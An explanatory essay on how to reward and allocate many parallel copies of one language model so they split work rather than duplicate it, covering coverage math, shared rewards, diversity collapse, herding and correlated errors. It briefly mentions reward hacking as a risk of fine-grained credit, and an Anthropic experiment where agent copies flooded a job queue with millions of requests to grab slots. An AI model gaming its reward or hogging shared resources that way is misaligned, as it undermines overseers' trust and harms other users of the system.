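# How to reward many copies of one AI model so that they divide work instead of duplicating it

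## Many copies of one model and one pool of work

A large language model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. A developer with enough hardware can run tens or hundreds of sessions from the same weights at once, all working on the same problem. Each session is a copy (many papers write "instance" or "agent"). The copies share the same weights, but each has its own context, which is the text it has read and written so far, and its own random draws.

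Running many copies of one model helps when they take different parts of the work, but often they don't. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude writing a compiler from scratch. While many separate tests were failing, each copy picked a different one. Then the copies moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so the 16 got no further than one would have. Designers can respond by changing the reward, or by changing how copies get their work, through labels, shared task lists or a coordinating session that hands out the parts.

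### Why developers run copies in parallel

The simplest reason to use many copies is speed, since one session does one thing at a time. In Anthropic's Claude Research product, a lead copy sends other copies out to search. This parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, according to Anthropic figures cited in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

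The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) also affects performance. The same product used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and scored 90.2% higher on Anthropic's internal research test. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement in such systems to the extra tokens, which would not have been useful in a single context because models handle very long contexts poorly. The 90.2% gain is therefore weak evidence that dividing the work itself helps.

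*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows why separate contexts help by modeling a task with W independent branches of equal length. The extra error grows with the square of W if one session works through all the branches in a single growing context, but only in proportion to W if each branch gets a fresh context. Ten branches would then produce roughly a hundred times the extra error of one branch in a single context, compared with ten times in fresh contexts, leaving aside the overhead of handing over results. A single session that clears its context between branches gets the same benefit, so in this model additional copies only save time.

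However, more copies cost more to run, and a copy that repeats another's work costs as much as one that doesn't. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a coding tool that runs several copies as a team, warns that token use grows with the number of active copies and suggests starting with three to five.

### What copies share and what can differ

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists three things that distinguish one agent from another: its context, its scaffolding (the surrounding software, including tools and files) and the underlying model. Copies of one model can differ only in their context, their scaffolding and the randomness of sampling.

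The designer decides how much the copies' contexts differ. In a Claude Code team, every copy loads the same project instructions and by default runs on the lead's model. The lead gives each copy a name, a starting prompt and sometimes a role, such as security reviewer, but the copies don't see the lead's conversation. Claude Code also offers forked subagents, which, according to Anthropic, inherit the whole conversation and so start with nearly the same context as their parent. In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a separate virtual machine each and a shared forum to talk in. Tools can differ too. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs a lead and its subagents from one set of weights, but the lead can only delegate, while the subagents can only search and read web pages.

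Random draws come from the way models write. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. A setting called temperature controls how readily the sampler picks less probable tokens; at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Even then the output can vary, because the load on a server changes the order of its arithmetic and hence the rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", produced 80 different texts at temperature 0. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are right, and a reader would hardly call them different answers. A higher temperature gives more variety, but copies can still differ in wording without differing in what they decide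 to work on.

Giving identical copies some difference that lets them take different parts of the work is called symmetry breaking. The easiest difference to add is a label. If each copy is told its number, copy 3 can take the third item on a list.

### Two copies and two hypotheses

In the example used throughout, two copies are looking for the cause of a fault, and there are two hypotheses, A and B. Checking A is worth 1 and checking B is worth 0.5. Each copy can check one, and they choose at the same time without talking.

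Coverage is the total value of the distinct items that at least one copy works on. It is 1.5 if the copies split up, 1 if both check A, and 0.5 if both check B. A collision occurs when two or more copies choose the same item and one would have been enough. A second copy on the same item is sometimes worth having, for instance when the first may well fail, but the example assumes that one copy always suffices.

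Some papers use "coverage" slightly differently. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses it for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, which was 77.3% with 60 independent answers per problem. Under both meanings, an item counts once, however many copies reach it.

Now suppose the copies have no labels and have read the same text. Whatever probability one of them gives to A, the other gives too. They follow a symmetric strategy: one rule of choice, possibly random, that every copy follows. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, whose motivating case is animals spreading over patches of food, write the expected coverage of such a rule as

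$$\sum_x f(x)\,\bigl(1-(1-p(x))^k\bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the value of item $x$, $p(x)$ is the probability that a copy picks it and $k$ is the number of copies. The bracket is the chance that at least one copy turns up.

With two copies that pick A with probability $p$, this becomes $1-(1-p)^2 + 0.5\,(1-p^2)$. Always picking A gives 1, and a fair coin gives 1.125. The best value of $p$ is 2/3, which gives 7/6, or about 1.17. Even then, the copies make the same choice five times in nine, and the expected value is a third of a point lower than with a clean split.

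*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this problem with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If the taxis share a rule, the best they can do is each toss a coin to choose a group, which serves 1.5 groups on average instead of 2. Emmons and colleagues expect this kind of symmetry to be common where AI systems use the same learned parameters. They also point out that players with the same rule can behave differently, because the rule can depend on what each player observes. For example, if the rule is "Take the item with your number", copies with different numbers take different items.

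### Equilibrium and the price of anarchy

The coverage formula gives the value of a rule, but it doesn't show which rule the copies will end up with if each responds to its own reward. Game theory addresses this with the idea of an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, possibly random, where no copy can gain by changing only its own choice.

The reward determines which choices are equilibria. If each copy receives the full value of whatever it checks, regardless of what the other does, it gets 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the only equilibrium has both copies on A. A shared reward instead gives every copy the same amount, set by the team's result, which here is the coverage. Two copies on A would each get 1, and either could raise that to 1.5 by moving to B, so both choosing A is no longer an equilibrium. Both ways of splitting up are equilibria, and so is the random rule with $p$ = 2/3, because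 a copy whose partner follows that rule expects the same reward from A as from B.

The price of anarchy is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the best attainable value. A ratio of 1 means no loss, so higher is better, despite the name. When each copy receives the full reward, the price of anarchy is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. When copies share the reward, the worst equilibrium is the random one, and the price of anarchy is (7/6)/1.5, or about 0.78.

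Authors use different conventions. Collet and Korman invert the fraction, so their ratio starts at 1 and rises as the outcome gets worse. They also compare the worst symmetric equilibrium with the best symmetric strategy, because players who can't coordinate couldn't divide the items without overlap anyway. By this more lenient measure, the full-payment rule scores 1/(7/6), or about 0.86, in the example when the fraction isn't inverted. Over all possible lists of values, they find that the rule's worst ratio is roughly $k$, or about 1/$k$ uninverted. This happens when a long list of items are almost equally good and all $k$ copies choose the one that is slightly better than the rest.

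### Measuring one copy's part

A shared reward doesn't show which copy earned it. A copy's marginal contribution is the team's result with that copy minus the team's result without it. When the copies split up, the marginal contribution is 1 for the copy on A and 0.5 for the copy on B. When both are on A, the team's result is 1, but each copy's marginal contribution is 0 because the other copy would still check A without it.

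The Shapley value deals with this by averaging a copy's marginal contribution over every order in which the copies could join the team. When both copies are on A, there are two orders. The first copy to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each copy averages 0.5, and the two values sum to the team's result of 1.

| Choices | Coverage (and each copy's shared reward) | Marginal contributions | Shapley values |
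|---|---|---|---|
| One on A, one on B | 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Both on A | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both on B | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Marginal contribution and the Shapley value give the same credit when copies do different tasks. When two copies do the same task, marginal contribution gives both zero credit, while the Shapley value divides the credit between them. The Shapley value is trivial to compute for two copies, but the calculation grows quickly as copies are added. It averages over every order in which the copies could join, and ten copies have over 3.6 million possible orders.

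### Where a reward can act on a copy

A session of a language model can't spend a bonus as a person can, and a "reward" for a copy means one of three different things.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Xu and colleagues score a whole team's attempt mainly by checking its final answer. They compare that score with the average over several attempts at the same question and apply the result equally to every token that every copy in the team wrote. A subagent that found the decisive page therefore gets the same credit as one that repeated its search. Xu and colleagues chose this method because they feared that finer-grained credit would invite reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When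 Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, also give every role the team's reward, and they observe that this rewards wrong and unfinished outputs whenever the team's final answer happens to be correct.

Because the copies share weights, training can't teach copy 3 something that copy 4 doesn't learn. It can only teach the model how to respond to a given context. If copies 3 and 4 read the same text, any update makes the same choice more likely for both, even if the designer carefully computes separate credit for each. Zeng and colleagues gave each role its own small trainable add-on to a frozen model, but the three copies that worked in parallel within a role still shared one add-on. Some developers avoid the problem by not training the workers. Zeng and colleagues note that Kimi K2.5's developers keep its subagents frozen because it is unclear which of them deserves the credit.

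At run time the weights stay fixed, and a score determines which output is kept or which copy gets more computing power. *Failing to Explore* (2026) divides 48 interactions among two to four threads that never communicate, then keeps the best result. On all three search tasks, this beat a single thread that had all 48 interactions. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller, a short program that monitors parallel attempts at a mathematics problem and determines whether to start another, continue one, look at its provisional answer, drop it or stop. At one setting, it used about 69.5% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 64 full attempts, with about the same average accuracy (45.3% against 45.2%). This kind of selection can save computation by stopping a duplicate early, but it doesn't make the next copy choose differently unless something in that copy's context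 also changes.

Finally, a designer can state the reward in the prompt as a scoring rule. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed each of two copies a table of payoffs, told it that the other player was the same model, and asked it to maximize its own reward in a single round without messages. The payoffs were not used to update weights or allocate extra computing power, so the rule worked only as far as the model could reason its way to a good choice. Across 13 models, games that rewarded the two copies for choosing differently were the hardest, and several smaller models scored close to the worst possible outcome.

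## Why copies of one model choose the same thing

Copies with the same weights and the same context give every option the same probability, apart from the small rounding effects that Thinking Machines measured, so only random sampling can make them choose differently. They differ more often when the model spreads its probability more evenly. If the model gives one hypothesis 90%, two copies both choose it 81% of the time, whereas if it gives ten hypotheses 10% each, two copies choose the same one only 10% of the time.

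### How training narrows the choice

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train a base model to continue text from a very large collection, then fine-tune it on example answers, often train it to favor the better of two answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how these stages affect the variety of answers from Olmo 3, an open family of models with a published version from every stage. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions on 15 tasks, at temperature 0.6.

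To compare meanings, they used an embedding model, a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The Vendi score condenses the similarities within a set of answers into an effective number of distinct ones:

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, scaled to sum to 1. The score ranges from 1 for sixteen identical answers to 16 for sixteen completely unrelated ones. The base model averaged about 3.4, and the fully trained models about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell to 1.3, so 16 attempts gave little more variety than one.

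The stage at which Olmo 3 lost variety depended on the training examples. One line of the model was trained to reason step by step on examples from just two teacher models, and it lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning in fine-tuning alone. Another line, trained to answer directly on a wider mix of sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and a further 23 points in preference training. Both lines ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

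Varied wording can hide this narrowing. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A designer who skims the outputs of 16 copies could easily mistake them for 16 different attempts.

Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a better model gives fewer different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the decline in variety remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

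Reinforcement learning also pushes a model toward a single choice because it usually maximizes the expected reward of one attempt. In the example with hypotheses A and B, a lone copy that picks A with probability $p$ expects $p + 0.5(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. For two copies that follow the same rule, the best $p$ is 2/3, so a model that has learned to do as well as possible alone has learned the wrong rule for a team. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to this objective itself. Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which counteracts the pressure without removing it and needs careful tuning. The Olmo 3 versions that kept 93% of their variety suggest that a real training run can stop well short of complete collapse.

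### The limit on luck

Suppose a designer could reverse all of this and make the shared probabilities as even as they liked. Luck would still fail to separate the copies reliably. If $N$ copies draw independently from one distribution over $K$ options, with $N$ no larger than $K$, then

$$P(\text{all differ}) \le \prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

For any two options with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the chance that all copies choose different options depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum and product, and it never falls when the product grows. Replacing both probabilities with their average keeps their sum the same and raises their product, so it never lowers this chance. An even distribution over the $K$ options is therefore best. Under it, the first copy can take any option, the second avoids the first copy's option with probability $1-1/K$, the third avoids both earlier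 options with probability $1-2/K$, and so on.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound, which depends only on $N$ and $K$. It holds for every model, and for any prompt and temperature that all the copies share. The table gives the best case for three combinations of $N$ and $K$.

| Copies | Options | Highest chance that all differ | Options covered on average |
|---|---|---|---|
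| 2 | 8 | 7/8, or 87.5% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.04% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 100 | about 63% | 9.6 |

Ten copies choosing among ten options almost never all pick different ones, but on average they still cover about 6.5 of the ten. That may be acceptable for a one-off search. Duplication is a bigger problem when every round has to go well. Two copies that must clear eight items in four rounds have eight, six, four and then two items to choose from, and Yuan and colleagues put their chance of never picking the same item in a round at no more than 27%.

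These figures assume even probabilities, which trained models rarely have. If one of the ten options has a probability of 80% and the other nine share the rest equally, ten copies cover only about 2.8 options on average. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, but it can't make the copies cover more options on average than even probabilities would. In DivvyBench, a test by Yuan and colleagues in which copies must divide targets without communicating, a higher temperature separated the copies on some steps but never reliably.

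The copies can exceed the bound only if their distributions differ. Yuan and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. If the smallest distance between any two copies is $\delta$, the chance that all the copies choose differently is at most $1-(1-\delta)^2/K$. For two copies and eight options, increasing the distance from 0 to one half raises this limit from 87.5% to about 97%. The limit reaches 100% only when the distance is 1. If a task needs several copies to choose the same item, a larger distance makes that harder, because two copies agree with probability at most $1-\delta$.

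### Herding in Anthropic's experiments

In August 2026 Anthropic described several cases in which copies of its models made the same choice from an enormous range of options. In one, 30 copies started work on a game at the same time, and each had to name a branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code). Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop", so at least 35% of all possible pairs of copies picked the same name, although they were free to make up any name. In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several copies in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

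Matching names do little harm by themselves, but copies also chose matching projects. When Anthropic asked a swarm of copies to work together and each make something impressive, over half chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can compile its own source code. The copies could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Evidently, being able to communicate doesn't guarantee that copies will divide the work.

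In another experiment, copies managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The fact that the agents were copies probably explains only part of this. Requesting more often helps any agent that does it, so a mixed group of agents would also have had a reason to flood the queue.

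Anthropic offers these cases as illustrations and doesn't report how often this herding occurs across all its runs. Measuring the frequency requires many answers to many prompts.

### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had put to a chatbot. Their main results cover 25 models at temperature 1.0. They used an embedding model to score the similarity of every pair of answers; answers to unrelated requests typically score 0.1 to 0.2. For 79% of model-request combinations, the average similarity was above 0.8. When they used temperature 2.0 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the most likely one, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

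The comparison with unrelated requests overstates these numbers, because two answers to one request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, sorted them by idea in two ways, and compared only answers with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the high scores, but a score of 0.8 doesn't establish that two copies had the same idea.

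How often answers contain the same choice is the more useful measure for dividing work, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted this for one request. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and a sculptor, the next most common comparison, appeared in 18.4%. Some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 with only one, 85.1% used the river, so two answers drawn at random from that group would both use it about 72% of the time.

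Jiang and colleagues described the answers to this request as two clusters, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant favorite and a long tail of rare alternatives. This matters for a team of copies because the models already give the alternatives small probabilities, and a different prompt might make them more likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. Many more of the new answers could not be classified, however. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, so there is little evidence that rewording the prompt adds new options.

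Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so 80% is near the high end. They stress that nobody has a matched set of human answers, and that people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The lack of a human comparison weakens the claim that models' answers vary less than people's. It matters much less to a developer running 30 copies, who loses the same amount of work when copies choose the same thing, whether or not 30 people would have done so too.

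### Teams that talk and sessions that make lists

The studies so far mostly concern answers that copies write alone. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied copies that talk to each other. Small teams, mostly running the model DeepSeek-V3, discussed a research topic over several rounds and then wrote one joint proposal. Each experimental setting produced 1,000 proposals, from 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics.

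Chen and colleagues calculated the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, for 50 proposals from 50 separate teams. As teams grew from three members to seven, the score rose only slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32, so bigger teams didn't make the final proposals much more varied. Dividing each score by the size of one team gives the diversity per member, which fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Almost all of that fall comes from dividing by seven instead of three, so this result, which seems the most relevant to large teams, is weaker than it looks. The experiment didn't measure how much the members of a team duplicated one another.

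In the transcripts of teams where one copy played a senior expert who set the direction, a junior member opened a turn by deferring to an earlier speaker, with a phrase such as "Building on...", in about 61% of sessions. Fewer than 1% of sessions contained a turn that opened by disagreeing. Later turns were also closer in meaning to the leader's opening (a similarity of 0.63) than they were to the first speaker's opening in teams of equals (0.44). Once one copy's message is in every copy's context, it becomes part of the shared input that makes their probabilities alike.

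Chen and colleagues tested several team structures. Teams in which every copy played a first-year doctoral student scored 8.08 across all topics, while teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65. A model judge rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88 for the students' proposals. The ranking of the structures depends on the measure. Teams with a leader came second when the score covered all topics together, but near the bottom when it compared proposals within a topic.

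The evidence on early communication is also mixed. In the main experiment, letting members write alone before talking gave more variety at the start. In a follow-up with copies playing senior researchers, proposals were more varied when everyone saw the full discussion from the start (3.13 against 2.67). Changing the temperature had less effect than changing the team. Scores were about the same at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, and lower at 0.7.

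Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, made a cleaner comparison between many sessions and one. They wrote 300 open-ended questions with the help of GPT-5, such as what a brick could be used for, and had a model list up to 16 perspectives on each. They collected one short answer per perspective in three ways. In the first, parallel copies each answered from one perspective, working alone. In the second, the model answered from one perspective at a time and was shown its earlier answers. In the third, a single session wrote all the answers in one pass.

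The single pass gave the most varied answers. With GPT-4.1-mini and 16 perspectives, its Vendi score in the first round was 6.67, against 4.75 for the serial setup and 4.20 for the parallel copies. The ranking at 16 perspectives was the same for two other models. Splitting the 16 answers among two, four or eight copies gave scores between those of the single pass and the parallel copies, and the score fell with each increase in the number of copies. The parallel copies also cost about 8.5 times as much as the single pass, because each had to read the instructions separately.

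The parallel copies overlapped even though each had a different perspective in its prompt. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the copies not seeing one another's answers. When the copies could read the first round's answers in the second round, their score rose from 4.20 to 5.10, which supports this explanation. But it can't fully explain the overlap, because the serial setup had access to its earlier answers from the start and still did much worse than the single pass. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that a model writing a list follows a convention from human text that each item should add something new.

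Reading other copies' work therefore seems to have opposite effects in the two studies, possibly because the instructions differed. Cui and colleagues told the model to avoid repeating previous answers, while Chen and colleagues had their teams work toward one joint proposal. Neither study covers long tasks. A single session can list 16 uses for a brick with less compute than 16 copies would need, but it can't carry out 16 long investigations at the same time.

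### Different histories and different models

In real use, copies seldom keep the same context for long, because an early random difference can lead to different files, different results and then different choices. For this reason, Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments. Its 45 copies that searched for software vulnerabilities all began with the same prompt, but over a long run they built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. They also shared a forum, so their separate histories may not be the only cause of these differences.

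Copies with different histories choose differently only if the task offers several sensible next steps. Carlini's 16 copies worked in separate sessions but all hit the same bug when they compiled the Linux kernel. Anthropic also expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

Mixing models changes the weights as well as the context. Chen and colleagues gave each of the three members of a team a different model (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4). For teams of "doctoral students", the average score within a topic rose from 2.76 to 3.40, with gains on 19 of 20 topics. In a smaller experiment on five topics, the "doctoral student" teams showed no gain, but the score for teams of experts rose from 2.20 to 2.94.

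Different models still have a lot in common. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models, although Schaeffer and colleagues show that answers with different ideas can also score about 0.7. Mistakes give more direct evidence. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports on a study of over 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agreement was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which a developer would most want on the team.

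## How many copies each line of work should get

In the two-hypothesis example, one copy always settled an item, so a second copy on the same item added nothing. In practice, a copy can investigate the right hypothesis and still miss the proof, so a second copy on that hypothesis may be worth more than a first copy on an unlikely one. The reward should therefore favor the division of copies that gives the team its best chance of success, rather than simply drive copies apart. Philosophers of science were working on this allocation problem long before anyone ran copies of a language model.

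### Why some should work on the weaker theory

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, starts with chemistry in 1787, when the old phlogiston theory of burning competed with Lavoisier's new chemistry. He imagines that the evidence favors the old theory by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon, when an experiment reverses the figures. Every chemist is rational, so they all work on the favored theory and all switch at noon. Each choice is sensible, but one theory always has nobody working on it, even though the two are almost equally likely throughout. Anyone who could assign the chemists would have kept some on each theory.

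One reply is that chemists can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher answers that a chemist who only wants to reach the truth herself should work on the theory she thinks is more likely. She has reason to work on the other only if she considers what her colleagues are doing and cares whether the group succeeds. Likewise, a copy can correctly judge that A is the more likely cause of a fault and still be more useful investigating B.

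*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) extends this argument to AI agents. It gives the example of peptic ulcers, which most researchers blamed on stomach acid after an influential mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria. In a more uniform community, the correct bacterial hypothesis might have disappeared. Human communities get some of this variety without planning it, because people differ in training and stubbornness. Copies of one model mostly don't differ in these ways, so a designer has to decide how many should work on the less likely hypothesis.

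### Sending each copy where it adds most

Kitcher's main example is a molecule whose structure chemists can look for with X-rays or by building models. Each method has a return function, which gives the chance that it produces the answer when $n$ people use it. One simple form is

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1-e^{-kn})$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that method $i$ would succeed given unlimited effort and $k$ measures how quickly effort pays off. Every additional worker helps, but less than the one before. Under that condition, a designer can find the best division one copy at a time, by sending each further copy wherever it adds most to the team's chance of success.

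Suppose hypothesis A is the cause of the fault with probability 0.7 and hypothesis B with probability 0.3. A copy working on the true hypothesis finds the proof half the time, and copies fail independently. The chance of success then follows Kitcher's function with $k = \ln 2$, which gives the following gains.

| Copies already on the hypothesis | Gain from one more on A | Gain from one more on B |
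|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.0875 | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.019 |

The first copy goes to A, and so does the second, because 0.175 is more than 0.15. The third goes to B, the fourth to A, and later copies keep alternating. A single copy making one attempt after another would follow the same order. After two failures on A, the probability that A is the cause has dropped from 0.7 to 0.37, so B is the better choice.

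With two copies, the best division puts both on A, and identical copies reach this division without any coordination if each follows its best guess. With ten copies, the best division puts six on A and four on B, which succeeds 97% of the time. Putting all ten on A succeeds only 70% of the time, because work on A doesn't help if the cause is B.

Kitcher's formula for the best number on the stronger method, out of $N$ workers, is

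$$n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

The second term doesn't depend on $N$. In the example it is about 0.6, so A gets at most two more copies than B, however large the team. Dividing the copies 70:30 to match the probabilities does slightly worse (95.7% with ten copies). A nearly even division also protects against bad estimates. If the true probabilities were the other way round, six copies on A and four on B would still succeed 95% of the time, compared with 30% for all ten on A.

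The one-at-a-time rule can go wrong when a line of work needs several copies before it makes much progress. Kitcher's second return function rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If five copies are enough to exhaust a hypothesis under this function, the first yields only about 10% of the possible return, and the third adds about 30%. With seven copies and the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the one-at-a-time rule puts five on A and two on B, for an 81% chance of success. Putting four on A and three on B would give 82%, so the loss here is small. The general remedy is to compare the effects of moving whole groups of copies. Kitcher makes a similar point about laboratories whose members all switch methods together.

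The rule also takes the number of copies as given. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models researchers who can either make a fixed initial investment to join a race to solve an important problem or continue their usual work. More entrants shorten the expected time to a solution, but too many take effort away from everything else. A copy also has to make an initial investment, because it must read about the project before it can contribute. If running a copy costs a tenth of what success is worth, the designer in the example should stop at three copies, because the fourth would add only 0.0875 of that value.

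Self-interested workers may not arrive at the best division on their own. Kitcher thought that competition for a prize could bring them close, and Michael Strevens later defended the rule that only the first discoverer gets credit. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg object that both models behave quite differently if two key assumptions are slightly weakened, as Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* explains. Their objection casts doubt on whether the incentive produces the best division, but it doesn't show that everyone should work on the likelier theory.

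### When copies fail together

The calculation above assumes that copies fail independently. But copies share weights and often context, so whatever makes one miss the proof may make the others miss it too. In the extreme case, a second copy on A repeats the first and adds nothing, so it should go to B, where it adds 0.15.

A much weaker connection is enough to change the decision. Let $r$ be the correlation between the successes of two copies working on the true hypothesis, so that $r$ is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The second copy on A adds

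$$0.7 \times \frac{1-r}{4} = 0.175\,(1-r)$$

which drops below 0.15 once $r$ exceeds 1/7, or about 0.14.

This can happen even when copies don't influence one another. Suppose that half of all faults are easy, so that a copy on the right hypothesis succeeds 70% of the time, and half are hard, so that it succeeds 30% of the time. The designer can't tell which kind this fault is. The average success rate is still one half, but if the first copy fails, the fault is probably hard. A second copy on A now adds only 0.147 to the chance of success, so B is the better choice for that copy.

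Published measurements are well above 1/7. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models on following paths in images and reporting a sequence of eight colors. Each model attempted 300 images three times. Runs of the same model tended to succeed on the same images, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.64 and 0.96. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and it equals the correlation when both runs have the same success rate. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

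Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied questions with numerical answers that people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 such questions and measured each error in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. If $N$ answers have correlation $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as the average of

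$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Thirty copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. In practice, averaging 30 answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. If the model's errors had been as likely to be too high as too low on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the copies' errors on any one question were almost uncorrelated after subtracting the model's average error on that question. The copies made separate draws, but from a distribution centered on the wrong number. This is the numerical equivalent of the easy and hard faults.

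The exact figure of 0.906 shouldn't be applied to other work because it depends on how widely the questions vary, and the answers to these ranged from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{90}$. On a set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, the correlation was 0.733. The models were also fairly small and had extended reasoning turned off. Still, a second copy on A would become the better choice in the example only if the task had far less shared error than any of these tasks.

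Making the copies disagree more doesn't necessarily help. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models, the spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a ten-copy team changed by about 1% at most. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams made of copies of a single model, but the combination was not reliably better than a team made of copies of the best model.

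Different-looking failures can also have the same cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined 34 partly correct programs for a problem about which values on a grid are connected. The programs failed on different inputs, in 16 distinct patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Eleven came from a single model. A designer who counted failure patterns would have greatly overestimated how many approaches the programs had tried.

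Switching to another model only partly reduces shared failures, and how much it helps depends on the model chosen. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

### When repetition is worth paying for

Some failures come from bad luck, and another attempt can fix those. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested this on 216 programming-contest problems with budgets of up to $2 per problem. They compared repeated answers, each from a single model call, with one long run of an agent that could execute and debug its code, and with three shorter agent runs that each had a third of the budget. The repeated answers solved the most problems at every budget. Contest problems suit this approach because each is self-contained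 and an automatic judge can check whether a program is correct.

Dong and Shigida also prove a rule for spending a large budget. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the best method is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

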